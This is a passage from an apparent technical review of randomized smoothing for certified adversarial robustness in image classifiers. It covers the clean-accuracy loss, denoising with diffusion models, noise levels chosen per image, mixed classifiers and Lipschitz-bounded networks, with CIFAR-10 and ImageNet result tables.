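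Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the unequal losses to the shapes of the regions, but they did not measure those shapes in a trained network. Noise could also reduce accuracy more for cats than for ships because people and networks recognize cats by finer details. The accuracy figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Missing detail or imperfect training?

Two recent papers give different causes for the trade-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* attributes it to too much noise, which "destroys class information". *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* attributes it to the need to train on noise, which it describes as degrading clean accuracy. Neither measures how much each cause contributes. The second explanation needs qualifying, because a smoothed classifier is far less accurate without noise training than with it. Noise training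 may make a network worse at labelling clean images in a single pass, but the smoothed classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of each image instead.

Noise can hide the detail needed to recognize an image. Cohen and colleagues added noise at σ = 0.5 to a photograph of a hummingbird at two sizes. The bird is easy to recognize at 224 × 224 pixels but hard to recognize at 56 × 56. The larger version has 16 pixels for every pixel of the smaller one, so more of the noise averages out and more of the picture survives.

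Levine and Feizi's results with uniform noise, which hides less of the image at σ = 1.0, support the same conclusion. Clean accuracy was 32 points higher with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, and differences in training probably don't explain the whole gap.

**Evidence for imperfect training.** Any accuracy that somebody achieves at a given σ proves that the noise leaves enough information for it. Better training at the same σ therefore shows how much of the loss was avoidable. Mohapatra and colleagues trained networks on 10, 25 or 50 noisy copies of each image at a time instead of one. The accuracy of the worst class changed as follows:

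| σ | 1 copy | 10 copies | 25 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67% | 76% | 78% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 68% | 65% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 46% | 51% | 52% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 22% | 28% | 27% | 3% |

At σ = 0.12, training on 25 copies restores the worst class's accuracy to 78%, the same as in the undefended network. At σ = 1.00, extra copies recover at most 6 of the 56 points the worst class lost. This suggests that imperfect training causes much of the loss at low noise, and that something harder to fix causes most of it at high noise. The evidence is limited because the worst class's accuracy varied by up to about five points between training runs.

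The collapse with 50 copies must be a failure of training, since the noise hides no more of the image than before. Mohapatra and colleagues took it as a sign of a more fundamental problem with noise-augmented training and called for methods that adapt the noise to the shape of the data. An optimization problem specific to those runs would also explain it.

Training on four copies instead of one brings the same limited improvement in overall clean accuracy, three points at σ = 0.5. Newer systems that remove the noise before classifying do better still, so the 2019 figures overstate the unavoidable loss.

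**How the two causes combine.** Suppose that a group of animals have the same blurry outline, and that 80% of them are dogs and 20% are cats. They differ only in a detail that covers four pixels and changes each of their colour values by 0.3, which is an ℓ2 distance of D = 0.3 × √12 ≈ 1.04. An ideal noise-trained classifier weighs the detail against the fact that most animals with this outline are dogs. It labels a noisy copy of a cat correctly with probability

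Φ(D/2σ − σ ln 4/D).

The correct label's share of the vote on each cat in the group is 96% at σ = 0.25, 64% at σ = 0.50 and 21% at σ = 1.00. The vote on every one of these cats therefore becomes wrong at about σ = 0.62, while the dogs stay correctly labeled throughout.

Some of the detail survives at σ = 1.00. A classifier that used only the detail, ignoring how common dogs are, would be right on 70% of the noisy copies of every cat and every dog, so its majority vote would always be correct. The noise-trained classifier is right on 82% of all copies, but its majority vote is correct only for the dogs. Noise makes the detail unreliable in any single copy, so training that scores copies one at a time teaches the network to rely on the outline instead. Cats lose accuracy in this example both because noise removes information and because of how the network was trained.

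In this example, a cat with a larger distinguishing detail would tolerate more noise, and real images vary in a similar way. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* used one fixed CIFAR-10 base model and found the σ that gave the largest certified radius for each test image. The best σ differed widely from image to image. Part of the loss therefore comes from using the same σ for every image, since a noise level that suits one photograph can hide the details that identify another.

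## Ways to reduce the loss: removing noise and adapting its level

Developers can recover some of the lost accuracy by removing the noise from each noisy copy of an image before classifying it, or by choosing a different noise level for each image. Noise removal has brought the larger gains so far. At σ = 0.25, a smoothed classifier with noise removal classifies up to 91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 77% in 2019. At σ = 1.0, most of the improvement disappears.

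### Cleaning each copy before the vote

In denoised smoothing, each noisy copy passes through a denoiser, a network trained to remove random noise, and then goes to an ordinary classifier. Salman and colleagues proposed this in 2020 to certify existing classifiers. A classifier's owner would not have to retrain it on noisy images, and a customer who can only send it images over the internet could obtain certificates too. They demonstrated the second case on commercial image-recognition services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai.

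With a denoiser D before the classifier h, the vote is now over the labels h(D(x + ε)). The certificate still holds because the Gaussian theorem applies to any base classifier, and D followed by h is a base classifier that takes a noisy image and returns a label. A poor denoiser lowers p_A and shrinks the radius, but it cannot make a certificate false. D must receive only the noisy copy. Giving it the original image as well would improve the votes but invalidate the certificates, because the base classifier would then change whenever an attacker changed the image.

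Some older defences also put a denoiser in front of a classifier to remove the adversarial perturbation, but stronger attacks soon broke them. Here the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender adds at a known strength, because the theorem bounds the effect of the adversarial perturbation.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser D for each noise level and compared two objectives. The usual one minimizes the squared error between the denoised and clean images, ‖D(x + ε) − x‖². The other penalizes D when the classifier's output on the denoised image differs from its label for the clean image. On CIFAR-10 the second objective gave better certificates. It requires gradients from the classifier, so for services whose internals they could not see, they trained the denoiser against substitute networks.

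At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, adding a denoiser raised the classifier's certified accuracy from 3% to 41% with full access to the classifier, and to 20% with substitutes. Denoising avoided retraining the classifier, but in 2020 it was less accurate than a network retrained on noise, which reached 45% certified accuracy and 77% clean accuracy. The best denoised version had 62% clean accuracy.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

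Better denoisers reversed that result. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing noise from photographs. During training it sees images of the form

√s · x + √(1 − s) · z,

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and s falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a series of steps. Dividing by √s turns this into x plus noise of variance (1 − s)/s, which is exactly the kind of noisy copy that smoothing uses. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, therefore used publicly available diffusion models as denoisers:

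1. Find the step at which (1 − s)/s = σ².
2. Add Gaussian noise at level σ to the image and multiply the result by √s.
3. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify that estimate with an off-the-shelf network.

These diffusion models represent colour values on a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles σ. On the usual scale, σ = 0.25 therefore corresponds to the step where s = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, and σ = 1.0 to the step where s = 0.2. The same diffusion model works for every noise level.

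For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and two classifiers. One was a wide residual network trained only on CIFAR-10. The other was a vision transformer, a newer and larger design, which had first learned from ImageNet-21k, a much bigger collection of photographs. They also fine-tuned both classifiers on denoised CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy was as follows:

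| Classifier | Undefended | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | about 90% | 77% | 66% |
| Wide residual network, off the shelf | 95.2% | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| Wide residual network, fine-tuned | – | 85.9% | 74.5% |
| Vision transformer, off the shelf | 97.9% | 88.1% | 77.0% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | – | 91.2% | 81.5% |

The best pipeline loses 6.7 points of clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 and 16.4 points at σ = 0.5, relative to its own undefended classifier. In 2019, the losses were 13 and 24 points.

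Denoising accounts for only part of the rise from 77% to 91.2% at σ = 0.25. Plain training on four noisy copies per image reaches 81.3% with the 2019 network design. The fine-tuned residual network, which uses no outside data, scores 4.6 points higher, and the vision transformer, which uses extra photographs, scores another 5.3 points above that. Both pipelines also use much larger networks. Fine-tuning helps more when the noise is stronger. At σ = 0.5, it raised the residual network's accuracy by nearly nine points, and without it that network did no better than the 2019 network.

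Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ImageNet without the defense, and tested the combination on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Clean accuracy was 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0% at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, compared with 67%, 57% and 44% in 2019. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 71.1%. This classifier, too, was trained on extra data.

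This approach requires more computation. On an A100, a data-centre graphics card, the CIFAR-10 pipeline processed 825 noisy copies per second, so a certificate from 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. The 2019 network took 15 seconds on older hardware.

### Why the gain fades as noise grows

At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the off-the-shelf vision transformer had 49.5% clean accuracy. The residual network had only 33.2%, well below the 47% of the 2019 network trained directly on noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reran the vision-transformer pipeline with 10,000 copies per image and found the same pattern, with clean accuracy of 86.6% at σ = 0.25, 73.5% at σ = 0.5 and 48.0% at σ = 1.0.

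Where noise has wiped out detail, a denoiser has to estimate it from patterns learned from photographs. A model trained to minimize squared error gives the average of the originals that could have produced the noisy copy. If the copy is equally compatible with a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is a blend of the two, unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Carlini and colleagues found that such one-step estimates were blurry but mostly faithful to the originals.

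Image generators normally avoid blur by working in many small steps, each removing some noise and adding a little new noise. The results look sharper, but the added details are often wrong. In Carlini and colleagues' examples at σ = 1.0, many-step denoising turned photographs into convincing pictures of something else. Off-the-shelf classifiers were therefore more accurate on the blurry images from one-step denoising. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also attributes a large gap between denoised and clean images to errors that build up over the steps.

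Fresh noise seems to be much of the problem. When Carlini and colleagues switched to a many-step method that adds none, the share of single denoised copies classified correctly went up:

| Classifier and method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, one step | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Residual network, many steps without fresh noise | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer, one step | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
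| Vision transformer, many steps without fresh noise | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

The residual network gained 18 points at σ = 1.0 without retraining, so an image with that much noise still contains more usable information than one-step denoising extracts. However, the method runs the diffusion model 35 times per copy, so computing a certificate from 100,000 copies is very slow.

Diffusion models also outperform the custom denoisers of 2020 partly because they train on many noise levels, while each of those denoisers trained on only one. Carlini and colleagues trained one diffusion model only at σ = 0.5 and another on the full range of noise, then used each to denoise images with noise at σ = 0.5 before classifying them. Accuracy was 60.1% with the model trained at one level and 72.3% with the model trained on the full range.

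### Variants, and a figure of 98%

Several later methods keep the denoiser but change the steps around it. DensePure (Xiao and colleagues, 2023) denoises each noisy copy several times with different random draws and takes a vote over the resulting labels. DiffSmooth (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a little new noise to each denoised image and takes a vote over the classifier's labels for several such versions, to reduce the effect of small denoising errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5, up from 36.0% for the best earlier method in their comparison, though Carlini and colleagues' own figure at that radius was 38.1%. Both methods run the classifier several times for every noisy copy.

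Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, drop the denoiser and return to training on noise, but they freeze most of a large pretrained network. One version trains 81,000 added parameters instead of all 86.6 million. This makes noise training practical for networks that few people could retrain from scratch.

Fu and Wang report over 98% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than 20 points above denoised smoothing, but their table does not support that margin because it compares different quantities. It lists their accuracy at *noise levels* of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 beside the competitors' certified accuracy at *radii* of the same values. The 98.2% appears to be accuracy at radius zero, so it should be compared with the 91.2% clean accuracy of the best denoised pipeline.

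Fu and Wang's 94.6% at σ = 1.0 is harder to explain, because it is nearly double what anyone else obtains. One possible explanation is that they enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs before adding noise. Vision transformers often take images of 224 × 224 pixels, seven times as wide and high as those photographs. Averaging over blocks of 7 × 7 pixels would then cut the noise from σ = 1.0 to about 0.14, and every certified radius would have to shrink by the same factor of seven. Their ImageNet results, where no such enlargement is needed, are unremarkable. The best accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 62.4%, compared with 77.1% clean accuracy for diffusion denoising at the same noise level.

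### The best figures on CIFAR-10

The next table compares Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned pipelines with the strongest single networks without a denoiser, which Sun and colleagues trained for their study of average certified radius. Each entry gives certified accuracy, with the same classifier's clean accuracy in brackets.

| Radius | No denoiser | Denoised, CIFAR-10 data only | Denoised, extra data |
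|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69.7% (81.1%) | 76.7% (85.9%) | 79.3% (91.2%) |
| 0.5 | 59.3% (76.6%) | 63.8% (85.9%) | 65.5% (91.2%) |
| 1.0 | 38.9% (59.3%) | 36.4% (74.5%) | 35.5% (81.5%) |

Up to radius 0.5, denoising gives higher certified and clean accuracy than training the network on noise. At radius 1.0, its certified accuracy is about three points lower but its clean accuracy is 15 to 22 points higher, a trade that many users would accept. Networks trained on noise are clearly ahead only at larger radii. At radius 2.0, they certify 20.6% of images, compared with 4.9% for off-the-shelf denoising in the rerun.

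In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (May 2026), Dhar, Xia and colleagues report high figures at every radius. They combine noisy inputs with layers that limit how strongly the network can amplify a change, and add further randomness inside the network. At σ = 0.25 they list 85.4% clean accuracy, 56.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 36.5% at radius 1.0. The clean accuracy and the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 are lower than those of the denoised pipelines.

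The third figure cannot come from the usual certificate, which cannot certify a radius above 0.95 with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies. It presumably rests on the paper's other guarantee, whose proof has a gap. Dhar and colleagues show that each block of the network at most doubles the distance between two inputs, and conclude that a stack of blocks also at most doubles it. But two blocks in a row can multiply the distance by four, and ten by 1,024. Until someone repairs the proof, the figures at large radii should not count as certified.

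### Why the noise level cannot simply follow the image

Even with denoising, every image gets the same σ, although the best level varies widely between images. Trying several levels on each image and keeping the one with the largest radius produces invalid certificates. The Gaussian theorem compares noisy copies of x and x + δ at the *same* noise level, but an attacker who changes the image may also change which level is chosen.

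A slight change in the noise level can reverse the vote. Noise at σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length very close to 27.7. Suppose a base classifier answers "horse" if a noisy copy lies more than 26.6 from the original photograph and "deer" otherwise. At σ = 0.5, "horse" wins 99.9% of the votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 1.55. If a change to the image far smaller than this radius makes the system switch to σ = 0.475, the typical noise length drops to 26.3, "horse" gets only about 20% of the votes, and "deer" wins.

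Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the limits in general. When the two noise levels differ, the worst base classifier no longer has a flat boundary. Its boundary is a sphere, as in the example, because the length of the noise gives away the level that produced it. For a lower noise level at the altered image, they calculated how close the two levels must be before any certificate is possible:

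| Images | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | within 5.4% | within 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | within 2.7% | within 4.7% |
| ImageNet | within 0.3% | within 0.6% |

The tolerated difference between noise levels shrinks as the number of pixels grows, because the length of the noise vector varies less relative to its average. These limits are the most generous possible because they assume the attacker doesn't move the image, so certifying a useful radius requires the levels to be even closer.

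Súkeník and colleagues concluded that several earlier methods had produced unjustified certificates. They built a valid method in which σ varies slowly enough across the space of images for the proof to account for the change, but this leaves little room to adapt σ to each image. Other researchers divided the space into regions with one noise level each and stored the regions as test images arrived. The answer for one image can then depend on which images came before it.

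Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, used a cascade that chooses from a small set of noise levels, using the highest one at which it can certify the image. A single diffusion model is the denoiser at every level. They also fine-tuned this model to denoise consistently when the original image is recoverable and to give varied outputs when it is not, so that the classifier does not assign all the unrecoverable copies to the same wrong class. The highest level that works often does not give the largest certified radius. An image may barely be certified at σ = 1.0, with a small radius, when σ = 0.5 would have given a larger one.

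### Certifying the choice of noise level

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, treats the choice of noise level as a classification problem of its own and certifies that choice too. Let σ(x) be the level the system picks for image x. The theorem says that if σ(x) stays constant within a distance R_σ of an image x₀, and the ordinary certificate at that level has radius R_c, then the answer stays the same for every x with

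‖x − x₀‖ < min(R_σ, R_c).

The proof is short. Within the smaller of the two distances, every image gets the same noise level, so the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier and the ordinary guarantee applies. Outside that ball, σ(x) can jump as abruptly as it likes. Súkeník and colleagues' limits concern attacks that change the noise level, and here no attack within the certified radius can. (The paper proves the theorem from the Lipschitz property of smoothed scores and comes with a computer-checked version.)

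To obtain R_σ, the system uses smoothing twice:

1. **Choosing the level.** A first network, the estimator, votes on noisy copies of the image at a fixed level, σ = 1.0 in the main experiments. Its classes are the available noise levels, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The margin of this vote gives R_σ.
2. **Classifying the image.** A second network votes on fresh copies at the chosen level. The margin gives R_c.

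Either poll can give a wrong result, so each is allowed half of the permitted failure probability α. The chance that at least one fails is then at most the sum of the two halves, α, whether or not the failures are related (the union bound). Splitting α this way barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.290 to 2.288 with σ = 1.0, 100,000 copies and 99% of the votes.

To train the estimator, the developer certifies each training image at every level, using only 100 copies, and records the radii. A wrong choice of level matters more for some images than for others. If the radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, only the middle level works, but if they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, any level is acceptable. The training target therefore weights each level in proportion to the exponential of its radius, giving weights of 14%, 71% and 14% in the first case and 32%, 36% and 32% in the second. Consistency regularization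 then makes the estimator's votes more lopsided, so that R_σ is less often the smaller of the two radii. The developer can then fine-tune the classifier at the levels the estimator picks.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for one fixed noise level and an average of 20.2 seconds for the cascade. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, just measuring the best noise level for the training images took 42 hours on 128 cards.

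### Does choosing the level pay?

The paper's CIFAR-10 results, all with diffusion denoising, support a narrower claim than its summary of "strong performance for both small and large radii":

| Method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 for every image | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
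| σ = 1.0 for every image | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

The dual method beats Jeong and Shin's cascade at every radius in the table, by six points at radius 0.5, but its clean accuracy is six points lower. A single classifier at σ = 0.25 beats both methods on clean images and at radius 0.5. A single classifier at σ = 0.5 beats the dual method in the first four columns. Neither single classifier was fine-tuned, and fine-tuning would probably widen their lead.

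The dual method does better only at radii too large for σ = 0.5 to certify. There it certifies slightly more images than σ = 1.0 does, with 70.5% clean accuracy instead of 48.0%. This is useful to someone who needs a few very robust answers and decent accuracy on the rest. But Sun and colleagues' noise-trained network certifies three times as many images at radius 2.0, though its clean accuracy is only 42.0%.

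The estimator is probably a weak point. Its noise must be at least as strong as the highest level available, or its own radius would limit the final one. It therefore has to identify the images that need weaker noise from strongly noised copies, which may have lost the relevant details. Images near the boundary between two noise levels also get a small R_σ, even when the vote on their class is clear.

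Removing the highest available noise level helps. With only σ = 0.25 and 0.5 to choose from, and no fine-tuning of the classifier, clean accuracy was 78.4%, almost five points higher than with a fixed σ = 0.5, but certified accuracy was one to three points lower at radii from 0.5 to 1.25. Adding a fourth level, 0.75, to the original three made the results worse at every radius.

The best evidence for the method comes from ImageNet. With noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0, the fine-tuned dual system had 74.0% clean accuracy, against 74.4% for a fixed σ = 0.5. Its certified accuracy was about four points lower than the fixed level's at radii 0.5 and 1.0 and one point lower at 1.5, but it certified 17.0% of images at radius 2.0, where the fixed level certifies none. The cascade certified 25.2% at radius 2.0 but had much lower certified accuracy than the dual system at radii 0.5 and 1.0.

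The theorem also allows a different classifier at each noise level. The estimator then sends each image to the classifier for its level, such as a denoised pipeline for σ = 0.25 or a noise-trained network for σ = 1.0. In the paper's experiments, better classifiers improved the combined system without any change to the method, so future progress in training either kind should improve it too.

### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

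Another way to recover clean accuracy is to let an ordinary network contribute to the answer. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, take a weighted average of two sets of class probabilities:

w · (robust classifier) + (1 − w) · (standard classifier).

The guarantee holds even if the standard classifier is completely vulnerable. At worst, an attacker can make it give probability 1 to a wrong class and 0 to the right one, which shifts the balance by 1 − w. If the robust classifier's lead over every rival class stays at or above (1 − w)/w, its weighted lead is at least 1 − w, so the answer cannot change. The weight w must be more than one half because no lead can exceed 1.

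Suppose that the robust classifier is a smoothed one with two classes. Its lead is large enough as long as the winner keeps a share of 1/(2w), so the Gaussian bound gives the mixture a radius of

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2w))).

With w = 0.8, the second term is 0.32. The radius falls from 2.33σ to 2.01σ for an image with 99% of the votes, and from 1.28σ to 0.96σ for one with 90%. With w = 0.6, the two radii fall further, to 1.36σ and 0.31σ, and any image with less than 83% of the votes has no certificate.

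Mixing lets the standard classifier correct the robust one where the robust one has low confidence. If the robust classifier assigns 0.55 to "cat" and 0.45 to "dog", and the standard one assigns 0.99 to "dog", the mixture with w = 0.8 outputs "dog". Mixing works well when the robust classifier is more confident in its correct answers than in its mistakes, and Bai and colleagues found that this was usually so.

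A longer paper, *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), adds a third network that sets w for each image according to whether the image looks attacked. On CIFAR-100, the mixture reached 85.2% clean accuracy, ten percentage points more than any model then listed on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. It kept 38.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

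Despite the name "adaptive smoothing", the 38.7% is an empirical result with no certificate. An attacker can try to make the third network give more weight to the standard classifier. Bai and colleagues trained the network against such attacks, but a stronger attack may exist. To restore the guarantee, a developer could keep w above a fixed minimum greater than one half and certify with that minimum, but this would limit how much clean accuracy the standard classifier can add.

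## Does the accuracy loss rule the approach out?

Critics can build a case against certified smoothing from four claims:

1. A useful certified radius requires noise of comparable size.
2. Noise of that size lowers clean accuracy a lot.
3. The certificates cover perturbations that are too small, or of the wrong kind, to justify the loss.
4. Other defences give more robustness for a smaller loss.

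Dhar and colleagues present the first two as a dilemma. On CIFAR-10, the case for ruling the approach out is strong at radii of 1.0 and above. At radii up to about 0.5, the answer depends on how often attacks happen and whether the user needs a guarantee.

### How much noise a radius requires

With 100,000 noisy copies, a Gaussian certificate cannot exceed 3.81σ. A radius of 0.5 therefore requires σ of at least 0.13, even if every copy gets the same label, and about 0.21 if the top class gets 99% of the votes. The noise has to be this strong in every direction because the attacker chooses the direction. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.13 has a total length of about 7, roughly fifteen times that of an attack of length 0.5.

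Better base classifiers classify more of the noisy copies correctly, so they need less noise to certify the same radius. In 2019, the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 came from σ = 0.5, and the best systems now use σ = 0.25. But no improvement to the network can bring σ below 0.13 at this radius if the certificate relies only on the votes of 100,000 noisy copies. The first claim is therefore correct, although the noise level can be well below the radius.

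### Whether the loss is too large

The best denoised pipeline loses 6.7 points of clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 and 16.4 points at σ = 0.5. An off-the-shelf version loses 48 points at σ = 1.0. The second claim is clearly true at σ = 1.0 and debatable at σ = 0.25.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the loss to an insurance premium, and suggests that a business might accept a loss of 2 points but find a model that loses 10 unusable. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose attackers use perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 0.5 and always fool the undefended vision transformer, which is right on 97.9% of clean images. The smoothed pipeline at σ = 0.25 is right on 91.2% of clean images and at least 65.5% of attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, smoothing reduces the total harm from mistakes once attackers alter more than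 about 9% of the images. If a mistake caused by an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 1%, and if it is a hundred times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* points out that most inputs to a typical system are clean. An app that sorts holiday photographs would probably never reach these thresholds, but a filter might if people make money by evading it.

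### What a certificate leaves out

Many harmless-looking changes to an image are longer than the certified radii. Raising every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 5 steps on the 0–255 scale brightens it very slightly, but has an ℓ2 length of 1.09, which exceeds 0.95, the largest radius that σ = 0.25 can certify. Changing each colour value in a patch of 5 × 5 pixels by 0.5 has a length of 4.3, which is more than even σ = 1.0 can certify. Even a slight rotation can exceed these radii. A smoothed classifier may handle all of these changes correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

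Attackers can use visible changes too. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the example of a stop sign with a few stickers. People still recognize the sign, but the stickers can fool a neural network.

Networks that are robust to small perturbations aren't necessarily robust to other changes. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training helped on average across many kinds of image damage.

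Many certified predictions can be wrong. In the ImageNet experiment in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images at radius 0.14, but only 56.1% were both certified and correct, so one certified prediction in five was wrong.

The radii can be called too small only up to a point, because a large enough perturbation changes what the picture shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered by up to 8/255 per colour value, enough to fool a robust network. From a small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. Such changes have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so a classifier with a certified radius of 2 on every CIFAR-10 image would have to give some pictures the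 wrong label.

### Acting only on certified answers

A guarantee against small perturbations is still useful to someone who can decline to answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes the standard procedure of computing the certificate for the received image, which an attacker may already have altered, and using the answer only if the certified radius is at least r.

This works because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x by less than r, producing x′. If x′ has a certified radius of at least r, every image within r of x′ gets the same answer as x′, including x. The attacker can therefore cause a refusal but, apart from a small chance of sampling error, cannot change an answer that the system acts on.

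With r = 0.25, the denoised pipeline with 91.2% clean accuracy gives a correct, certified answer on 79.3% of clean images. An attack can lower σΦ⁻¹(p_A) by at most its own length, so an image with a radius of 0.5 keeps at least 0.25 under any attack shorter than 0.25. At least 65.5% of images therefore still get a correct, certified answer under such an attack, ignoring the slight extra loss from sampling. Wrong certified answers stay below 9%, because the attack cannot cause a certified mistake on an image that the classifier gets right when clean.

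Such a system suits tasks where a person can take over the refused cases, such as screening medical images. It suits driving less well, since an attacker might do enough harm just by making the system refuse. It must also compute a certificate for every input, though checking a single radius takes much less computation with Voráček's betting method.

### Guarantees without noise

A designer can obtain certificates without noise by limiting how strongly a network amplifies changes in its input. Smoothing makes Φ⁻¹ of each vote share 1/σ-Lipschitz. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a similar limit, L, for its list of class scores built into its layers, so a single run gives both the answer and the certificate. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the ℓ2 radius as

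R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

The factor √2 appears because the two scores can move towards each other. If the list of scores moves by a distance s, the gap between two of them narrows by at most s√2. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.6, the certified radius is 0.42.

In an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' limits together usually gives an L so large that the radius is close to zero. Designers therefore hold every layer's limit at 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. They then train the network to produce large gaps between scores. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 closed it. The Lipschitz-bounded network had a guaranteed radius of 0.24.

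In 2024, Hu, Leino and colleagues published an improved recipe for such networks. Trained without generated images, their design has 81.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.9% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 108/255, or about 0.42. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaced convolutions with shifts of the network's internal image features and adjusted the orthogonal matrices so that they stayed very nearly orthogonal throughout training. The resulting network reached 85.0% clean and 43.3% certified accuracy. A version twice as large, trained with additional images from a diffusion model, reached 92.7% and 55.8%.

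These certificates have no sampling error, but a program can still compute them wrongly. A common method for estimating a layer's amplification approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and overstates the radius. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of an older certifier with exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier approved 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but too many test images had adversarial examples within that distance for this figure to be correct. They also warn that LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic makes its bound depend on rounding errors during training.

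### The defences compared on CIFAR-10

The adversarially trained networks in the table are at the top of RobustBench's two ℓp model lists. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the ℓ∞ network, and Wang, Pang and colleagues trained the ℓ2 network in 2023. According to Bunzel, RobustBench had no model newer than 2024 as of July 2026. Where a row lists several accuracies, they are in the same order as the sizes in the next column.

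| Defence | Clean | Robust accuracy | Norm and size | Guarantee | Extra training data | Network runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0% | ℓ∞ 0.031 | None | None | 1 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 93.7% | 73.7% | ℓ∞ 0.031 | None, tested only | 300 million generated images | 1 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 95.5% | 85.0% | ℓ2 0.5 | None, tested only | Generated images | 1 |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2%, 58.8%, 43.3% | ℓ2 0.14, 0.28, 0.42 | Proof | None | 1 |
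| LipNeXt, larger | 92.7% | 81.7%, 68.6%, 55.8% | ℓ2 0.14, 0.28, 0.42 | Proof | Generated images | 1 |
| Denoised smoothing, residual network | 85.9% | 76.7%, 63.8% | ℓ2 0.25, 0.5 | Proof, with a 0.1% failure probability | None | About 100,000 |
| Denoised smoothing, vision transformer | 91.2% | 79.3%, 65.5% | ℓ2 0.25, 0.5 | Proof, with a 0.1% failure probability | ImageNet-21k photographs | About 100,000 |

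For adversarial training, robust accuracy is the share of images on which a standard set of attacks failed, which may overstate the true value. The figure for the certified methods may understate it, because it counts only images with a proof of robustness. The gap between 85.0% and 65.5% at ℓ2 size 0.5 therefore doesn't establish that the adversarially trained network is more robust, let alone by how much. The ℓ∞ results also concern a different set of perturbations from the ℓ2 results.

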